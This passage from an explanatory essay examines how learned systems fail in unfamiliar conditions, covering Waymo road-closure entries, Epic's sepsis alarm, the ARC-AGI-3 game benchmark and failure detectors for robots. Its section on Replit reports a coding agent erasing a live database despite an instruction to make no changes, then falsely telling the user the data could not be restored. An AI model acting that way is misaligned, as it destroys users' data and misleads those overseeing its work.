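Waymo's average safety record is much better than its handling of closures might suggest. According to company figures cited by Potter, its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury. The accuracy of these figures depends on whether Waymo compared its cars with human drivers on similar roads.

Even if the figures are exact, a system with a good average can perform poorly in a rare situation. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and Waymo's cars have 0.18. Suppose also that one mile in 100,000 runs through a road closure, where Waymo's cars have 100 injury crashes per million miles. Closures would then add 100/100,000, or 0.001 crashes per million miles, to Waymo's average, which is less than 1 percent of 0.18. Yet the cars' injury crash rate in closures would be 100 times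 the average human rate.

The 11 entries reported for October and November caused no collisions or injuries. With so few cases, the chance of a collision could still be as high as about 24 percent per entry, at 95 percent confidence and treating the entries as independent. Several cars entered the same closure, so the real uncertainty is greater. A car that enters a construction zone also puts workers at risk, and unlike passengers, they did not choose to ride in it.

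People also drive into construction zones, and a fleet that handles road closures badly can still reduce total injuries by preventing many ordinary crashes. These failures therefore don't show that replacing Waymo's cars with human drivers would make the roads safer. They matter for deciding where the cars should operate and what Waymo needs to fix.

### A sepsis alarm in hospitals

A system can perform poorly for a long time without a visible accident. One example is a hospital alarm for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, developed a model that scores each patient's sepsis risk from their record. Epic fitted the model to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, and hundreds of hospitals later used it.

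In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. With an alert at a score of 6 or higher, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

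The model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, but they made up only 7 percent of all sepsis cases.

Wong and colleagues also measured how often the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random scoring would do this 50 percent of the time. The model did it 63 percent of the time, compared with the 76 to 83 percent that Epic had reported.

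Different patients may explain part of this gap, and that part would be due to distribution shift. But Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic, and a different definition can lower a model's measured accuracy even on the same patients. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model.

The pandemic provides clearer evidence of a shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent, while the number of patients in hospital fell by 35 percent. Severe COVID-19 can resemble bacterial sepsis on the measurements the model uses, so some of these patients were in danger. The study did not measure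 how many alerts were correct.

Epic revised the model in 2022. According to the health news outlet STAT, the company changed its definition of sepsis, made the model depend less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Antibiotic orders resemble the dashboard light in the driving example. They often accompany sepsis, but doctors place them because they already suspect an infection.

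*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence of this weakness. With scores from the whole hospital stay, Epic's original model ranked patients with sepsis above other patients 87 percent of the time. This fell to 62 percent with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance with only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, an early sign of suspicion. Much of the apparent accuracy came from information that doctors had added to the record because of their own suspicions.

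A weak predictor can still help if it prompts people to act sooner. In a randomised trial in one emergency department, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) sent Epic's sepsis warnings to doctors and pharmacists for some patients but not others. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warnings and 3.0 hours without. Their study, *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System in the Emergency Department Setting*, tested the warnings together with the staff's response, whereas the Michigan audit tested only the predictions.

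### A coding agent deletes live data

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a business application with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that erased the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Fortune described the case in *AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database in "catastrophic failure"* (2025).

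Lemkin discovered the loss and questioned the agent, which replied that it had "panicked" after seeing empty query results. It also told him he could not restore the data, but the restore function worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything.

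The agent's explanation is weak evidence about the cause, since a language model can give a plausible but inaccurate account of its behaviour. The agent may have followed a practice from development work, where programmers often erase and rebuild a test database without harm. The same command does lasting damage to a live database with no backup. The agent may also have overlooked or disregarded an instruction it had already received, as the shopping assistant overlooked the emailed checklist.

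Replit's fix works whichever explanation is right, because an agent with no access to the live database cannot erase it, however likely its policy is to issue the command. The company reduced the action space because it could not rely on the learned action set to exclude dangerous actions.

### How the failures recur

The closed-lane entries and the deleted database are both cases of **confident wrong action**, in which a system smoothly carries out a normal action where it is harmful. A policy's probabilities compare the available actions but do not measure whether the situation is familiar. If a network scores "continue" at 6 and "stop" at 1, it gives continuing a probability of 99.3 percent. It can produce the same scores for an ordinary lane and for a closed one that resembles it.

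**Stopping where stopping is unsafe** happens when designers treat stopping as the safe response to any difficulty. Braking before the smoke would have protected the Zoox car, but stopping once it was inside left it in the middle of an emergency scene. The Waymo car should have stopped at the flooded road but kept going. No single fallback action is safe in every situation, so the system needs some understanding of the danger to choose a safe one.

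A system may also **repeat a failed action**. Suppose a policy chooses an action with probability 0.95, the action fails, and nothing in the policy's input changes. The system will try that action 19 more times, on average, before it tries something else. In a fleet, several vehicles can also make the same mistake. If three human drivers each had an independent 1 percent chance of misreading a closure, all three would misread it about one time in a million. Three cars running the same software in nearly the same conditions could all misread it close to one time in a hundred, which may be why several Waymos entered the closure at Burlingame.

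**Gradual decline that no one measures** is harder to document because it leaves little evidence. The Michigan audit shows an unnoticed weakness but not a decline, since the sepsis model may have performed poorly there from the start. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) give a measured example in *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*. They built seven models to predict kidney damage in US veterans' hospitals and tested them on patients from the following nine years. The models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before but increasingly overestimated the risk. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the change.

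A deployed system's errors can also go unrecorded. If a doctor treats a patient after an alert and the patient stays well, the record may not show whether the alert was correct. If a driverless car crosses a closed lane without hitting anything, no one files an insurance claim. In both cases, someone has to look for the mistake deliberately.

### Telling distribution shift from an ordinary fault

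Systems often fail in unfamiliar conditions without the unfamiliarity causing the failure. For example, a camera blocked during a snowstorm is a hardware fault, even if the car has never driven in snow. To identify the cause of a failure, investigators need records from inside the system and tests that change one possible cause at a time.

| Evidence | Result that suggests distribution shift | Result that suggests another fault |
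|---|---|---|
| Training records | Similar situations or good responses are scarce | Many close matches include the right response |
| Replay on the same software | Failure appears as conditions move away from the training data | Failure also occurs in familiar conditions |
| Internal logs | Working sensors, but the network misidentifies the scene | A broken sensor, or correct recognition followed by a bad rule |
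| Retraining with the missing examples | Failure falls with the rest of the system unchanged | Failure remains until engineers change a rule or a part |

Failure counts should be divided by the number of encounters. Suppose a company's logs show that its system entered familiar closures in one of 1,000 encounters and unfamiliar closures in five of 100. The failure rate is 50 times as high at the unfamiliar closures, which supports the explanation that the system fails because they differ from its training data. But these closures may also be harder to see. To check whether missing training examples contributed, engineers could train a second copy of the system on closures similar to the unfamiliar ones, then test both copies on the same new closures of that kind. If the second copy does much better, the missing examples were at least part of the cause.

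Retraining needs a control because it can change more than the intended behaviour. Engineers should retrain a second copy on the same amount of ordinary driving data. If both copies improve equally, the benefit came from extra training in general. Repeating the test with several random seeds would show whether the improvement is consistent, since D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with equal scores on ordinary data can perform differently in stress tests.

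Investigators could check a medical model in the same way by applying one definition of sepsis to patients from the original hospitals and the new one. If accuracy falls only at the new hospital, the likely cause is a difference in patients or record-keeping. If it falls equally at all of them, the original evaluation was too favourable. For a coding agent, investigators could replay the task with the same instructions on a live database and a disposable one. If the agent erases both despite the instruction, the cause is a general problem with following instructions rather than unfamiliarity with live systems.

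Waymo and Zoox have not published enough for outsiders to run these tests. The driving cases fit the claim that learned behaviour becomes unreliable outside its training data, but bad priorities, lost instructions or badly chosen fallback rules could also explain them.

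## Can a trained model learn an unfamiliar environment while acting in it?

Engineers can change how a system behaves by retraining it, rewriting its rules or restricting its action space. Its behaviour can also change without any of these, because a policy with memory bases each action on everything it has observed so far in the session. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, write such a policy as

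π_θ(aₜ | u, a₀, o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁).

Here θ stands for the weights, u for the instruction, and each a and o for a past action and what the agent observed after it. The weights stay the same throughout the session, but the probabilities of the next action can change as the list of actions and observations grows, which is called in-context learning.

Suppose the warehouse robot's camera starts mirroring its images. A gap that appears on the left is really on the right, so the robot steers left and sees the gap move the wrong way. If its training included reversed controls or something similar, the policy might give "left" a probability of 0.95 before this observation and "right" 0.95 after it. The learned action set changes without any change to the weights because the situation the policy responds to includes what has happened so far.

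In-context learning offers a way around the problem of the two worlds that produce identical recordings. Waiting at a blocked aisle earned 5 in both worlds, while reversing earned 10 in world A and 0 in world B. Over 20 blocked aisles, a policy without memory loses at least 50 in one of the two worlds. With memory, the robot can reverse at the first aisle, learn from the reward which world it is in, and take the better action from then on. This policy loses nothing in world A and 5 in world B.

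To learn an unfamiliar environment while acting in it, a robot needs more than memory. Its training must have made it likely to try an action and use the result, and the trial must not take too long or do too much damage.

### Training in a single environment

Xi and colleagues tested how well such habits carry over after narrow training. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five text environments, then tested every copy in all five. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), item crafting as in *Minecraft* (TextCraft), household tasks (ALFWorld), and a grid world with objects to find and move (BabyAI).

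The table shows each copy's score in its own training environment, before and after training, and its average change in the other four.

| Training environment | 3B model, same environment (%) | 3B model, other four (points) | 7B model, same environment (%) | 7B model, other four (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 15 → 88 | +6.3 | 29 → 87 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 24 → 42 | +4.7 | 31 → 46 | +5.9 |
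| TextCraft | 15 → 74 | −0.7 | 34 → 81 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 13 → 92 | +4.9 | 27 → 92 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 62 → 87 | +1.4 | 67 → 89 | −3.2 |

The copies learned more than the specific tasks they trained on. When the larger model trained only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5 percent. But little of what the copies learned was useful in a different environment.

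The largest gain outside the training environment came from a shared skill, searching. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 29 to 47 percent. In one case examined by Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained model searched for the key details.

The largest loss was also on WebShop, where training on BabyAI lowered the larger model's score from 29 to 10 percent. Unlike WebShop, BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues conclude that the model came to depend on the list and failed to use valid actions properly without it. They did not retrain the model with the list hidden, which would have tested that explanation directly.

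In some failures, the model had earlier results in its context but did not use them well. A copy trained on ALFWorld kept repeating nearly the same search and the same answer on a SearchQA question. On WebShop, a language model classified the failures, and errors in which an agent contradicted or forgot earlier results made up 4.3 percent of them for copies trained on WebShop and 21.9 percent for copies trained in other environments.

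### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues then trained the larger model in two environments, one after the other. It usually learned the second about as well as a model trained only on the second, and it forgot little of the first. After training on WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 86.3 percent on WebShop and 82.5 percent on TextCraft, compared with 86.5 and 80.9 percent for models trained on each alone. Training on all five environments in sequence worked about as well as training on a mix of them.

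This widened the range of environments the model could handle, but helped much less outside that range. The average score in the three remaining environments rose by 3.8 points across all 20 ordered pairs, compared with 3.4 points after training in one environment. The choice of pair mattered far more than the number of environments. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the average in the other three by 15 points, while training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered it by 5.

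The experiment used only two environments, so it can't show what happens after training in thousands. Both models are also small and date from 2024.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn unfamiliar games while playing them. The ARC Prize Foundation released it on 25 March 2026 (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It has 135 games, each with several levels, and players receive no rules or stated goal. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how the games work.

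The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player can use at most five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell, and some games allow only some of these actions. The player knows the whole action space from the start but has to discover what each action does. Nothing moves between turns, so the player has time to think.

The designers excluded letters, numbers and cultural symbols, such as green for "go", and relied on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and purposeful movement. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs combined. They published 25 of the games and kept 110 private, designing the private ones to have different mechanics. The official scores come from the half of the private games used to test commercial models.

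If the typical person who completes a level needs h actions and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

(h/a)², with a small bonus for beating the human figure.

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person on a level gets 25 percent for it. ARC Prize stops a model that reaches five times the person's count, so every completed level earns at least 4 percent. Later levels count for more, because the first is a tutorial that a player can sometimes pass by luck. A model can therefore complete some early levels and still score below 1 percent. For example, if every game had five levels, weighted from 1 to 5, the first two would carry 3/15 of the total weight, and a model that completed only those could score as little as 0.8 percent (3/15 of 4 percent).

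The leading models all scored below 1 percent at launch, as did new models in May. Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The table shows official scores on the private games under ARC Prize's standard set-up. The March figure uses a slightly more lenient scoring rule that ARC Prize adopted after the launch.

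| Date in 2026 | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |

### What went wrong in May

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs, along with the models' written reasoning, and found three common kinds of error. AI coding tools did the first analysis, and a person checked the findings.

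Models often identified what an action did but not how to use it to solve the task. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint. It never combined these facts to find the solution, which was to rotate the container to the right position and then dip it to copy a target pattern.

Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as *Breakout*, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle. In other runs, models mistook games for *Tetris*, *Frogger* and *Pong*. Knowledge of other games was harmful here because the models used their actions to test rules that did not apply. The robot arm made a similar mistake when it reached for the place where the salad dressing used to be. In both cases, the system responded to a new scene as if it were the familiar one it resembled.

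A model could also pass a level while inferring a false rule about the game. Opus 4.7 passed the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. The history had changed its behaviour, as in-context learning requires, but the rule it inferred was wrong. In June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a related problem: the newer model passed early levels but still committed to a wrong subgoal.

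### The same model with a better memory

Part of the difficulty came from the test software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described two ways the standard set-up caused GPT-5.6 Sol to lose information. The set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only the moves and the brief notes in its replies. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold about 42 frames at most, while people take about 50 actions to complete one level of a public game.

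OpenAI ran the model again with its reasoning preserved and with compaction, which replaces old parts of a conversation with a summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in both set-ups and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard set-up, the model has to decide what to write down for later. The Provider Adapter set-up preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. The rows show different settings for how much the model reasons before it replies.

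| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Both columns come from Astra with the same weights, and the main difference was what it could remember. This is strong evidence that Astra learned the games while playing. If it had already known their rules from training, losing its earlier thoughts and observations should have hurt it much less. Some of the drop in performance may have another cause, though, since a player who knows the rules can still lose track of a plan.

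TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard set-up and maximum reasoning. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so compaction probably accounts for much of the 61.5-point difference in the last row, though ARC Prize did not report separate tests of the two features. Without private reasoning, the model may have put more of its thinking into its visible replies, which the standard set-up keeps. That would explain why it scored higher in the standard set-up with no reasoning than with low effort.

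Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, which many news reports compared, come from different set-ups. TNW says the fair comparison is 62.7 percent for Astra against 7.8 percent for Sol. Even the standard scores may not be perfectly comparable across companies. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts some differences between providers' settings if testers report them clearly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He considers it fair to use a general feature open to every customer, but not software built around the benchmark.

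In the foundation's paper, software that researchers had designed around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one public game but left it at 0 on another game. The adapter consists of general features, so success with it is better evidence about the model than success with that software.

GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100 percent with an adapter, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

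### Notes and programs

Astra kept track of each game in a shorthand it made up while playing. One game has coloured mechanisms that the player can lengthen, shorten and rotate. Astra recorded which cell on the screen controlled which mechanism, the current length of each, and plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. In another game, it noted the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything.

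Notes like these reduce a grid of 4,096 cells to a few facts the model can use to plan. They also address the first error from May, because they connect each control with a change the player needs. Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra and written its own equations for reflections in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

In a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code, which made its action space practically unlimited. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened on the screen. Such a check can expose a false rule before the model builds a long plan on it. Opus 4.7 had no such check when it carried its theory about teleporting into the second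 level.

Smaller models can use the same approach. Tufa Labs won an early prize in the foundation's open competition with a system that used an open 27-billion-parameter model, which played by writing and running Python. ARC Prize reported that the team found hand-built tools lowered the system's performance. In December, Tufa Labs won the competition with a score of 72.56 percent, according to Faisal. However, the entrants built their systems for these games, so their scores are weaker evidence that a model can learn an environment nobody prepared it for.

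### Comparison with people

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The median includes only people who completed the level, not those who gave up or ran out of time, so it describes the more successful players.

When the foundation says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that at least two people completed each game, usually out of about ten who tried it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, among the public games, all ten players completed the easiest, but only two of 14 completed one of the hardest. Overall, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42 percent. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 percent on these games, so a model that scores 100 percent does much better than an average person.

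The comparison counts only actions, not thinking. This is a reasonable way to measure how much experience a player needs, but it leaves out the difference in cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while a person's attempt cost about $13 before bonuses.

### Familiar games or a general method?

Astra's training may have included so many games and puzzles that the private games were no longer very unfamiliar. It may also have taught the model a general way to explore, such as trying each control, recording its effect, guessing the goal and testing the guess.

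Some evidence supports the first explanation. The foundation believes that developers, intentionally or not, trained models on large numbers of tasks like those in its two earlier benchmarks. Those benchmarks represent colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour names in its reasoning although the testers had not told it which number stood for which colour. The paper warns that a developer could do the same for ARC-AGI-3 by training on artificial games that resemble the benchmark's own. From March, developers had 25 public games to imitate, and the best score rose from below 1 percent to 62.7 percent in six months.

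To guard against this, the designers kept most of the games private. These differ from the public games, so a model could not have memorised their solutions from the public set. The effect of memory also supports the second explanation, because Astra evidently needed information from the session. Its low number of actions fits either explanation, since a player may need few trials because it reasons well from each result or because it has seen many similar games.

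The two explanations also overlap. Suppose a robot trains in 10,000 mazes. It could memorise a route through each, which wouldn't help in a new maze, or it could learn to keep one hand on the wall, which works in any maze whose walls all connect to the outer one. In the second case, the new maze's layout is out-of-distribution but the kind of problem is familiar, and the robot has learned a general method because its training was broad. The method still fails if the robot starts beside a detached block of walls, because it will circle the block indefinitely.

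Both explanations are probably partly right, but outsiders can't measure how much each contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model's training only in general terms, as years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Without access to the training data, outsiders can't tell how closely the private games resemble anything in it, or predict how well Astra would do in an environment that differs from it more than those games do. OpenAI could test the two explanations by training two copies of a model, one with game-like environments and one without, and giving both the same new games.

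The results show that a model can act well in an environment missing from its training if it can explore and remember what it finds. They do not contradict the claim that a policy trained on fixed data becomes unreliable beyond that data, because Astra's training included reinforcement learning and Astra gathered new information with every move.

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize calls the benchmark's scope "tightly bounded" and does not regard Astra's score as proof of artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and one trial can settle what a button does. Outside such games, the same action can have different results. If a robot's gripper holds wet boxes either 50 or 70 percent of the time, the robot needs about 60 trials to tell which, with a 5 percent chance of error either way.

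Each game also has a definite goal. The player has to work out what it is, and the game moves to the next level when the player achieves it. A shopping assistant, by contrast, may get no signal that it has ordered the wrong items. The games do not test whether a model can balance several aims or notice that its user's aim has changed.

A mistake in the games does little more than use up actions, and players can restart a level. A driverless car can't learn about floodwater by driving into it, because exploring is itself dangerous. A method that relies on trying every control would therefore be a bad choice for the car. The games also don't change until the player acts, while traffic keeps moving as the car decides what to do.

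### Proving an open conjecture

Mathematics provides evidence on the related claim that models only repeat what was in their data. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. The conjecture states that if no single line in a network of points and lines is the only connection between two parts, then some collection of loops together uses every line exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces are such a collection, because each edge borders two faces.

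No proof existed for the model to copy, so the result contradicts the simple form of the claim. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, because a new proof can combine definitions and methods that mathematicians have already published, as most proofs by people do.

Search and checking can turn a rare success into a dependable one. A model that produces a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts will produce about five in 50,000, but those five are of little use unless someone can tell them apart from the failures. In mathematics, a person or a proof-checking program can do this by checking each step.

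Checking each step before the model goes on to the next can also guide the search, just as feedback after each action shortens the search for a five-step plan. OpenAI mentions the conjecture only in passing, as a contrast with the model's low game scores, and does not say how much searching or checking the proof took.

In two results from July, Sol settled a decades-old conjecture but scored only 7.8 percent on games that many untrained people can finish. Sol already knew the rules of mathematics, and a checker can reject a wrong step in a proof without further consequences. In the games, it had to discover the rules by acting, while the software it ran with kept discarding its reasoning.

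## How can failures be detected and the learned action set widened?

A proof checker catches a wrong step before it does any harm. Robots and driverless cars have nothing as reliable, so engineers give them detectors that estimate whether a situation is unfamiliar or an attempt is about to fail. A detector lets a system stop or ask for help, but expanding what the system can do usually takes further training.

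### Warning signs

The easiest way to detect a possible failure is to check the probability that the policy gives to its chosen action. If the warehouse robot's policy gives "left" a probability of 0.35 and "right" 0.33, a monitoring program can refer the choice to a person. This check misses wrong actions that the policy rates as highly probable, as when the network gives "continue" a probability of 99.3 percent in a closed lane.

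A detector can also measure how far an input lies from the training examples. It usually compares internal features, the numbers a network computes from an image before it chooses an action. The Mahalanobis distance divides each feature's difference from its training average by the amount that feature normally varies. Suppose brightness in the recordings averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and camera tilt averages 0 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5. An image with a brightness of 120 and a tilt of 3 degrees is 1 standard deviation from the average on brightness and 6 on tilt. If the two features vary independently, the combined distance is √(1² + 6²), or about 6.1.

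*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a distance of this kind with a check on whether a robot's successive plans are consistent, and it needs no recordings of failures. But Chen and colleagues' brightened images showed that distance does not measure how much a change harms performance.

A third signal is disagreement among several networks, each trained on a different random sample of the same recordings. The networks tend to agree where the recordings determine the right action, but may not elsewhere. The two braking rules, for example, agree at every recorded load but not at 40 kilograms. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses such a group of networks to estimate how uncertain a policy should be about its demonstrator. Networks with the same inductive bias can still agree on a wrong answer, and each extra network requires more computation.

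Engineers can also train a small network to predict failure directly from the policy's internal features. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, using 3,180 robot runs in which people had marked any failure. They trained the predictor only on the steps before each failure, because the steps after a robot drops a cup, for example, don't show what led to the drop. This improved early detection by up to 30 percent over the best previous trained detector, and the predictor added less than a millisecond per step. The main drawback is that someone has to collect and label failures.

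### Choosing a threshold

All of these detectors produce a score, and engineers must choose the score that triggers an alarm. Suppose the warehouse robot makes 1,000 deliveries, of which 50 would fail without help. Three thresholds might give these results:

| Alarm threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 48 | 2 | 285 | 14 |
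| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 25 | 19 | 57 |

At a threshold of 0.5, only 10 percent of good deliveries set off an alarm, but most alarms are false because good deliveries outnumber failures by 19 to 1. Suppose each alarm costs $20 of a worker's time, and a correct alarm prevents the failure. If a missed failure costs $200, 0.5 is the cheapest threshold, at $4,700, compared with $7,060 for 0.3 and $5,880 for 0.8. If a missed failure costs $1,000, 0.3 is the cheapest, at $8,660.

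Many failure detectors for robots set their threshold by conformal prediction, which uses past runs to limit false alarms. An engineer might take 99 successful deliveries, sort them by their highest failure score, and set the threshold at the 90th lowest score. A new successful delivery from the same distribution is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it exceeds the threshold at most 10 percent of the time. *FailureSpot* (2026) lets the threshold change during a run, because scores also rise and fall during successful runs.

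This guarantee does not cover missed failures, and it no longer holds when the distribution changes. For example, dim lamps in a second warehouse might raise the scores of good deliveries so that 40 percent exceed the threshold of 0.5. The robot would then give 380 false alarms instead of 95, and workers might start to ignore the alarms.

### Why no detector can work everywhere

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm could learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Such an algorithm trains only on familiar examples, but must then classify a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones in unknown proportions. It succeeds if, in every environment considered, its error approaches the lowest that its candidate rules allow as the training data grow. They proved that no algorithm can succeed if every environment is possible, unless the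 candidate rules all flag the same inputs.

One obstacle is that an open aisle and a closed one can produce the same camera image, in which case no rule that uses only the image can be right about both. The best compromise depends on how often each occurs, which cannot be estimated from data without any closed aisles.

Detection can be impossible even when normal and faulty inputs do not overlap. Suppose the recorded loads range from 0 to 20 kilograms but include nothing between 13.6 and 13.8. A reading of 13.7 could be normal or could mean that the scale is faulty, and the recordings fit both explanations. A detector that flags every unrecorded weight will flag nearly every delivery, since exact weights rarely repeat, but one that accepts any weight close to a recorded one will miss the fault. More recordings narrow the gaps between recorded weights but never eliminate them.

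Fang, Li and colleagues proved this second result for sets of rules with limited complexity. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended it to detectors that may use any rule. Their result holds even when some environments are allowed to require far more training data than others. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved further impossibility results for the measures researchers commonly use to compare detectors.

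Detection becomes possible with stronger assumptions. If every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can accept anything within τ of a recorded example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and false alarms become rarer as recordings cover more of the familiar region. If the size of that region also has a known limit, Garov and Chaudhuri can calculate in advance how many recordings are enough.

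This assumption is reasonable for a warehouse robot moved to a hospital, but much less reasonable for a car approaching a closed lane, which may differ from an open one by a few cones. Detectors can therefore work well in practice, but only where their assumptions hold. Fang, Li and colleagues conclude that engineers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

### How recent detectors handle unfamiliar tasks

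Podolinsky and colleagues set limits on both kinds of error. Their method looks for a threshold h that satisfies

P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and early-detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the engineer chooses α, β and the accepted risk δ. An early detection is an alarm at or before the moment of failure. Whenever the method certified a threshold, both limits held in tests without a shift to new tasks, whereas they held in 57 to 71 percent of the tests of earlier detectors. On unseen tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40 to 86 percent of the certified tests, compared with 0 to 21 percent for the earlier detectors. This is a large improvement, but a certificate that fails at least 14 percent of the time on new tasks is no longer a guarantee.

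Failure detectors may do better if their own training includes disturbances. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added clutter or distracting objects to scenes, reworded instructions, and ran the robot's policy again. They used these runs both to train the failure predictor and to set its threshold. The table gives each detector's F1 score, averaged over nine threshold settings. F1 equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of failures caught.

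| Robot policy | Alarm on every run | Detector built on ordinary runs | Detector with disturbed runs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Disturbed runs helped in every case, but on the real robot running π0, raising an alarm on every run still scored higher than either detector. Constant alarms get a high F1 score when failures are common, and their score of 0.73 here implies that about 58 percent of the runs failed. The detectors' average scores also include strict settings at which they catch few failures. Even so, these results give little reason to rely on that detector.

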